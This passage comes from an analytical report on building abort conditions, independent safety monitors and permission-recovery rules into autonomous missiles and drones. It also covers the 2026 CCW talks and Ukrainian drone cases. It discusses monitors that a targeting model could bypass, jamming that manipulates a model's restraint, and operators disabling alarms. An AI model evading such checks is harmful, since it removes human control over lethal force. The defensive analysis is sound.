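| Limit on area | No effect if the clinic is inside | Helps if planners choose an area that civilians rarely enter |
| Limit on types of target | Helps if the weapon can tell a clinic from a barracks | Helps only if the weapon responds to people near the target |
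| Limit on number of attacks | Limits how many wrong buildings it hits | Limits how many groups of people it hits |
| Timely deactivation | Helps if someone discovers the error and can reach the weapon | Helps if someone is watching and can reach the weapon |
| Self-destruction after a set time | No effect before that time | No effect before that time |

Most of these measures do more to reduce the risk of civilians arriving than the risk of relying on an outdated record. A shorter flight leaves less time for a family to arrive, but it does not help if the record omits the clinic that has been there for three years.

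The experts kept changing the text until the last evening. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from 1 September, describes a draft that still included operational limits, the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and an assurance that only a human could change its target and mission parameters. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the text allowed autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised. On that reading, a weapon could abort by itself without breaking the rule about human changes, if the abort condition was set before launch.

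On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph covered manufacturing and other issues. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. Afterwards, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The December wording is therefore only a rough guide to what the group adopted.

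According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair also clarified that the text covers weapons that choose what to attack within a category, as distinct from those used against targets the attackers have determined. The missiles at Minab flew to a building that officers had selected, so rules built on this distinction would probably not have applied to them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

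By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. However, the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

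The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument by consensus, and the experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it considered a missed opportunity.

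About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Russia had argued in September that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to keep human control. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, describes Russia as leading the opposition and the United States as hesitant about a binding treaty but willing to look for a compromise.

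Other countries' positions are less clear. Antena 3 reports that European and NATO states, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. But it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Türkiye, Japan and South Korea among the countries that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a protocol to the convention would bind the states that joined it.

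Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so Russia alone couldn't block a treaty there, but the treaty would bind only the states that chose to join. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined the ban on cluster munitions.

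## How abort conditions can be built in

People have the legal duty to cancel an attack, but in its last minutes they may be unable to see the target or communicate with the weapon. They can still decide before launch what should make the weapon abort. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, compares this to an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander could write an "advance control directive" in the same way, with time to think and consult experts. Devitt describes a method for writing these directives but does not specify what they should contain.

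### Six conditions

The table shows how six abort conditions would deal with the three errors from the earlier examples: a barracks that has become a clinic, a family that has moved into the gatehouse of a working garrison, and a boarding school that an analyst mistook for a barracks.

| Condition | Trigger | Response | Clinic in the old barracks | Family in the gatehouse | Boarding school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
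| Record expiry | Too long since anyone checked the target's function | Launch software refuses the target until someone checks | Yes, if the new check covers function | No | Only if the check questions the original identification |
| Time and area limits | Flight lasts too long or leaves the area | Weapon stops or asks its operator | No | Makes it less likely | No |
| Required match | Seeker doesn't find what the description requires | Weapon doesn't attack | If the change is visible | Only if the description rules out people | If the description fits barracks and not schools |
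| Protected-site veto | Aimpoint is too close to a listed site, or the seeker recognises one | Software refuses the launch, or the weapon turns away | If someone has listed it or it is recognisable | Rarely | If someone has listed it or it is recognisable |
| Sensor health | Blocked camera, conflicting positions or unfamiliar images | Weapon loses the permissions that rely on that sensor | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
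| Loss of link | No valid message for a set time | Weapon follows the default for that target | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |

Record expiry, which aborts the strike if the target record is too old, only requires software to compare two dates, so it would work even for a missile with no camera. A flight timer doesn't need a camera either, but it measures how long the missile has been flying, not how old the record is. A protected-site list includes a new clinic only if somebody has noticed it. Expiry is therefore the only condition that can catch an outdated record when no person or sensor has detected the change.

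The expiry date follows from the earlier model of ageing records. If *r* is the yearly chance that a site changes its function, *L* the loss from a missed change and *B* the loss from a false abort, the risk reaches the abort threshold after

*T* = ln(1 + *B*/*L*) / *r* years.

With *L* at 20 times *B*, this gives the earlier figure of about five years if *r* is 1%, and about one year if *r* is 5%. If there is a chance *q* that the record was wrong from the start, ln(1 − *q*) must be added to the numerator. A *q* of 1% shortens the five years to about four. If *q* is above 4.8%, *T* is negative, which means nobody should use the record until a second source has confirmed what the building is.

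An expiry rule can't distinguish a school from a barracks. It would have blocked all 1,000 of the seven-year-old records in the earlier example, although 932 were still true. But a block before launch only leads to another check, and at an hour per record, 25 analysts could recheck all 1,000 in a 40-hour week. The software has to refuse the target, not just display a warning, because commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old records before the strike on Minab. It should also require the image or report the analyst used with any new date, since otherwise a hurried officer could type in today's date.

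Directive 3000.09 already calls for time and area limits, which mainly give civilians less time to arrive. To enforce them, the weapon needs a clock and an estimate of its own position. If jamming makes that estimate uncertain, the weapon should allow for the error. For example, a drone whose estimate may be off by 300 m should turn back 300 m before the boundary.

Under a required match, the weapon aborts unless it confirms the target. A stored photograph can't reveal that a barracks has become a boarding school. If planners instead specify what a working barracks should have, such as a guarded gate and military vehicles, the school will probably fail the test, but some real barracks may fail too.

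The protected-site veto needs a list of sites and a distance around each one within which the weapon may not strike. A veto like this could have saved the hospital at Kunduz. However, the Minab school was less than 100 yards from the naval base, so a veto covering everything within 100 m of a school might have shielded part of a real military target. Planners could require a person to review such cases individually.

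The sensor-health condition does not catch any of the errors by itself, but it stops the weapon from treating an obscured camera's output as evidence that the area is clear. If smoke covers the lens, the seeker will report no playground even if one is there. Losing the link to the operator also reveals nothing about the target, but it matters because the operator might have recognised any of the three errors.

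Two conditions can require different actions at the same time. Musandu (2014) proposed switching rules for autonomous weapons that included disarming and self-destruction. If the same sensor data trigger more than one rule, the weapon cancels any action it hasn't yet carried out and waits for new data. Waiting is sensible when one rule permits an attack and another forbids it, but it is less useful when a drone is running out of fuel and can't wait long.

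### A separate monitor

Abort conditions do little good if the software that guides the weapon can ignore them. Engineers face the same problem with aircraft and robots, and often put the safety check in a separate, simpler program. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard design. A high-performance controller, which may include a neural network and is not guaranteed to be safe, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks whether this is still safe and, if not, switches to a simple, safe controller.

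*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safe controller performs one preset manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 uses a related idea. A second controller, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. The safe controller doesn't have to do everything the advanced one can, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes. In a weapon, for example, it would never need to find or hit a target.

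The main advantage of a simple monitor is that people can test it thoroughly. If it receives one yes-or-no signal for each of the six conditions, there are only 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations. Testers can try all of them and the 4,032 possible changes from one combination to another. Testers could not try every image that a recognition program might receive.

But Auto GCAS works with quantities such as height and speed, which instruments measure well, and no instrument measures whether a building is still a barracks. A simple monitor can check a date or a radio link almost perfectly. To check that what the camera sees matches the intended target, it depends on a recognition program, which may report a wrong match with high confidence. The monitor can withhold permission to attack until it receives a recent match from a working camera, but it can't check that the match is correct.

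In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that the binding check should be outside the AI model, ideally in hardware the model doesn't control, because an enemy who can manipulate the model's inputs can often manipulate its restraint too. Before a strike, the weapon would pause for a limited time and abort if permission didn't arrive. Aborting by default suits a target from a seven-year-old record better than a missile launcher identified minutes ago, for the reasons given in the comparison of defaults.

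Even a perfect monitor checks only the conditions on its list. Jules Hurst, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, writes that algorithms lack the general context to notice their own mistakes. A human driver who hits a pedestrian stops, whereas a self-driving car might continue. The planners of the Grdelica attack could have listed people on the bridge as a reason to abort and still not have thought of a train. A required match reduces this problem because planners describe only the scene in which the attack may go ahead, not everything that could go wrong. But if the description mentions only a bridge, a bridge with a train on it still matches. Planners could add that any large moving object should stop the attack, but this would cause more false aborts.

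### What the weapon does after it stops

Auto GCAS can use the same manoeuvre every time, but no single abort action is safe for a weapon in every location, because the weapon carries explosives and sometimes fuel, and it has to come down somewhere.

A loitering munition can wait over the area, but while it waits it uses fuel and stays within reach of air defences, and the last check of the target gets older. The order still has to specify what the munition should do when fuel runs low.

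A weapon that aborts its attack can divert to open ground or the sea, but planners need current information about that area too, because shepherds or fishing boats may now be where they expected nobody. Diverting to a second target is a new attack, and the information about that target may be just as old.

A missile can **disarm** its warhead. A disarmed one-tonne missile still hits the ground at 240 m/s with about 29 megajoules of energy, roughly what 7 kg of TNT releases. That is much less than the energy released by the 1,000-pound-class warhead listed in the U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021), but the impact could easily kill people in a clinic. The unexploded warhead may also lie in the rubble until somebody finds it.

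The weapon can destroy itself in the air. This spares the building but scatters debris over whatever is below, and nobody can reverse it if the alarm was false.

These dangers change the abort threshold. Let *F* be the expected loss from the fallback action itself, which occurs whether the record is true or false. Aborting is then better only when

*p* > (*B* + *F*) / (*B* + *L*).

If *L* is 20*B*, the threshold is 4.8% over empty desert, where *F* is close to zero, and 9.5% over a crowded town, where *F* might equal *B*. The best moment to abort may therefore be well before the last abort point, while the weapon is still over empty land.

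False aborts also cost money, which gives users a reason to switch the abort conditions off. NAVAIR's *Tomahawk* (2025), a page from the US Navy's aviation command, prices a new Tomahawk at about $3.64 million. If each of the 47 false aborts in the earlier example destroyed a missile, the loss would be about $170 million. A unit that lost several missiles this way might well raise its thresholds or disable the alarm.

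It helps to place the abort switch outside the unit under pressure to strike, and to record every override with a name and a reason. Users also need a legitimate way to restore a suspended system. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing automated systems, warns that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have an incentive to avoid detection instead of fixing the fault. To restore a system, it proposes a period in which people confirm every important output, then a supervised trial and an audit of what went wrong. This process could work for a type of weapon that had aborted too often, but not for a missile in flight.

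### Calling a missile back

A data link lets people stop an attack for a reason nobody wrote down in advance. The Tomahawk has had one since 2004, when the Block IV version entered the fleet. According to NAVAIR, operators can use the two-way satellite link to switch the missile to any of 15 preset alternative targets or to new coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area and send back information about damage from its camera. DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet* adds that the missile reports on its own health and accuracy. Neither source describes cancelling an attack, but redirecting the missile to an empty stretch of sea would have much the same effect.

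The missiles that hit the Minab school probably had this link, since the U.S. Navy listed the previous version, Block III, as retired by 2021. If so, operators could have redirected them in flight. Public accounts describe warnings missed in the years and weeks before launch, but none during the flight.

Someone would have needed great luck to discover the error during the flight. The Navy gives the missile's range as about 1,600 km, which it would cover in less than two hours at the 240 m/s used in the earlier examples. Suppose there was a 50% chance that somebody would discover and report the error within seven years, with every hour equally likely. The chance in any given hour would then be about 1 in 88,000.

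Recall is more useful when the attack itself produces new evidence. If the first of several missiles hits a school, survivors may telephone or a drone may film the playground, and operators could still redirect the remaining missiles, though they would have to act faster than the commanders at Kunduz did. Recall also suits the case of the family in the gatehouse, because a drone operator who sees them arrive can report it within a minute or so.

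### Getting permission back

A weapon that has lost permission to attack may later appear to meet the conditions again. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that in the classic Simplex design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, and adds a way to return control to the advanced controller. For a weapon, never restoring permission is the most cautious rule, but a one-second radio fault would then end the mission.

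In a second 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes a middle course, which he sums up as "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A weapon should lose a permission as soon as a mandatory condition fails. It should regain the permission only when good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source agrees, an operator gives new approval, or some combination of these. The permission should also stay tied to the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if the sensor image, the tracked object or the software version changes before the attack.

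Suppose a drone is two minutes from a military truck. The table compares two rules. Under the simple rule, permission returns as soon as the link returns. Under a version of Oktenli's rule, permission returns only after 15 seconds of unbroken contact and a new approval.

| Time | Event | May it attack under the simple rule? | May it attack under Oktenli's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The operator sees the truck standing alone and approves | Yes | Yes |
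| 10 s | Jamming cuts the link | No | No, but it may keep flying and tracking |
| 30 s | A bus stops beside the truck | No | No |
| 40 s | The link returns for one second | Yes, on the approval from 0 s | No |
| 41 s | The link drops again | No, but it may already have started its dive | No |
| 70 s | The link returns and holds | Yes, on the approval from 0 s | No, but it sends a new picture |
| 85 s | The operator sees the bus and refuses | No, if the refusal arrives in time | No |

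The simple rule fails because the approval given at 0 s was for a truck standing alone. Every approval could likewise be tied to one version of the target record, so that an analyst's correction would cancel the approval automatically and somebody would have to look at the target again. At Minab, this would have worked only if the analyst's remark had reached the targeting database, and it never did.

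Requiring the link to keep working for a set time filters out brief recoveries. If a badly jammed link works in a random half of all seconds, it is almost certain to work for at least one second in any 30, but the chance that those 30 seconds include 15 good ones in a row is about 0.03%. The requirement also excludes some usable links, since a link that works in 95% of seconds has a 46% chance of working through the next 15 without a break. Oktenli therefore doesn't want the same waiting time for every weapon. Real interference also comes in bursts, and an enemy may be able to pause its jamming for longer, so the new approval is probably more important than the waiting time.

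So far, the evidence for such rules comes from simulations. Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) combines five kinds of evidence, including trust in the sensors, operator confirmation and the time since permission was lost, into a score between 0 and 1. The score determines which of four stages of recovery the system enters. The software went through more than 27,000 simulated trials, but the report lists important gaps. There is no formal proof that the rest of the system can't bypass the check, and the software hasn't been tested with real hardware.

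### Does jamming create a sanctuary?

If a weapon loses permission to attack whenever its link fails, an enemy can protect a target by jamming the area around it. Oktenli answers that leaving permissions unchanged during jamming "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that a jammed weapon keep the abilities that don't depend on the missing evidence, such as navigating, tracking or returning to a set area. It could still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

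Aborting when jamming cuts contact is a good rule for attacking a barracks, which will still be there tomorrow, but a weaker one for attacking a missile launcher, which can leave during the jamming. Stopping every drone at the first loss of contact could also give up much of what Ukrainian drones gain from autonomous navigation.

The pilot's approval could instead outlast the link for a limited time. Suppose there is a 2% chance per minute that a civilian comes close to an armoured vehicle that the pilot has just checked. If the link fails with 25 seconds of flight left, the chance that a civilian comes close in that time is about 0.8%, well below the 4.8% threshold, so the drone may continue. The approval would expire after just under two and a half minutes. On a busy street, where the chance might be 20% per minute, it would expire after about 13 seconds. Targets would therefore keep some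 protection in places with many civilians, and attackers who accept the threshold have to accept this as well.

### Two cases from Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian officials and drone experts believe nobody was steering it. It was one of about six drones flying together. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting radio signals.

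Investigators found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of such drones. They said one contained images of the terrain and code showing what the drone had learned to attack. They think operators sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was meant to choose exactly where to strike. The Insider reports that the drone's training covered propane tanks, but it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching them.

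The findings come from one side in the war. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because the drone could have followed a programmed route. The code is stronger evidence, but its source is less clear. Meduza says the readable computer came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider mentions computers from the wreckage of other drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

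Most of the six conditions would have made no difference. The record was not out of date, because the site was still a petrol station, and the drone would have met a requirement to match propane tanks if it had reached them. A veto on civilian sites would have worked only if the people who chose the station had wanted one. Abort conditions only apply the limits that people choose to set, so they can't correct a decision to attack a civilian place.

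Two other rules might have saved lives. A rule that the drone could attack only with a working link would have prevented its operators from using it without an antenna. A rule to stop when people were nearby might also have worked, provided that the drone could recognise them and had somewhere safe to go. The three victims died although the drone missed its target, so a drone that responded to an abort by blowing itself up beside the same building could have killed them too.

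The other case is older and less certain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their own communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it.

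Drones sent to attack whatever they find have no record of a particular target that could expire. If the account is true, the operators cut the link on purpose, so a rule to stop when contact was lost would have prevented the test. Protection for civilians would have depended on the area and time limits and on what the recognition software could tell apart. Area and time limits could work well where every civilian has left, but they wouldn't protect a soldier trying to surrender.

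Small Wars Journal adds that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to find out afterwards what happened. A monitor could at least record which conditions held at each moment. That record would help investigators only if it survived the explosion or the weapon transmitted it beforehand.

### Testing whether a weapon refuses

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how the US military should test systems that use AI. Testers must keep a dataset that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. The manual also calls for tests of failures and degraded states, early detection of changes in the data, and support for systems that can disengage or return to a safer mode. These requirements are useful, but testers could include many unusual images and still never test how a system handles a stale record, because a clinic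 can look familiar even when its record is false.

Test plans must report accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the least useful here. In the earlier example with 1,000 targets, a weapon that never aborts makes the right choice 93.2% of the time, because 932 of the records are still true. A weapon with the detector makes the right choice 93.3% of the time. Recall, the share of changes caught, distinguishes the two weapons because it is 0% without the detector and 70% with it. The detector's precision, the share of its aborts that are justified, is about 50%.

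Good scores for one part of a system may also mean little in the field. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of modules and systems may not correspond directly to operational performance. Testers should therefore put the whole weapon, including its monitor and its operator, through cases with a known right answer:

| Test case | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The record expired yesterday | Refuse to launch |
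| A playground and new entrances are visible at a recorded barracks | Abort |
| A barracks and a clinic look identical from the air | Report that the image can't settle it |
| People arrive after the weapon has locked on | Abort if a safe fallback remains |
| Smoke covers the camera | Withdraw permissions that rely on the camera |
| The link returns for one second | Keep permission withdrawn |
| Every condition holds | Attack |

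Software researchers already write tests in this form. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), a program that acts on outdated permission must be denied. If evidence is missing but may still arrive, the correct result is to hold, with a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. In another test, a program that replaces an earlier one must get its own new permission. Similarly, a drone that takes over from one that has been shot down should not inherit the first drone's approval to attack.

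The main result should be the rate of correct refusals:

attacks the weapon correctly refused / attacks it should have refused.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) measures something very similar for software agents that resume work after an interruption. In 112 scripted operations, the agent's permission was out of date, for instance because it had expired or been revoked. A system that didn't recheck permission refused none of them, while one that rechecked before each sensitive step refused all 112. The second system also completed all 16 tasks in which permission was still valid, and another 16 after obtaining fresh evidence. Those 32 tasks matter because a system that refused everything would also have scored 112 out of 112.

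The software only had to look up whether a permission was valid, which is much easier than judging a building from the air. If the cases were a random sample, 112 refusals out of 112 would show with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about 2.6% of such cases. To show a miss rate below 1%, a weapon would need 299 correct refusals with no failures. Since only about 7 in 100 records were stale in the earlier example, testers would have to add stale ones deliberately, and most trials would have to take place in simulation.

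Oktenli suggests that testers also plot a weapon's permissions over time while they interfere with its sensors and link, to see whether the weapon loses permissions when it should and whether it regains them too early. He notes that the Pentagon's rules don't yet make this measurement standard. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until testing methods mature. That exclusion might cover a vision-language model that compared the seeker's image with the written record, so the manual may have no test procedure for the most promising way to detect that an old barracks now houses a clinic.
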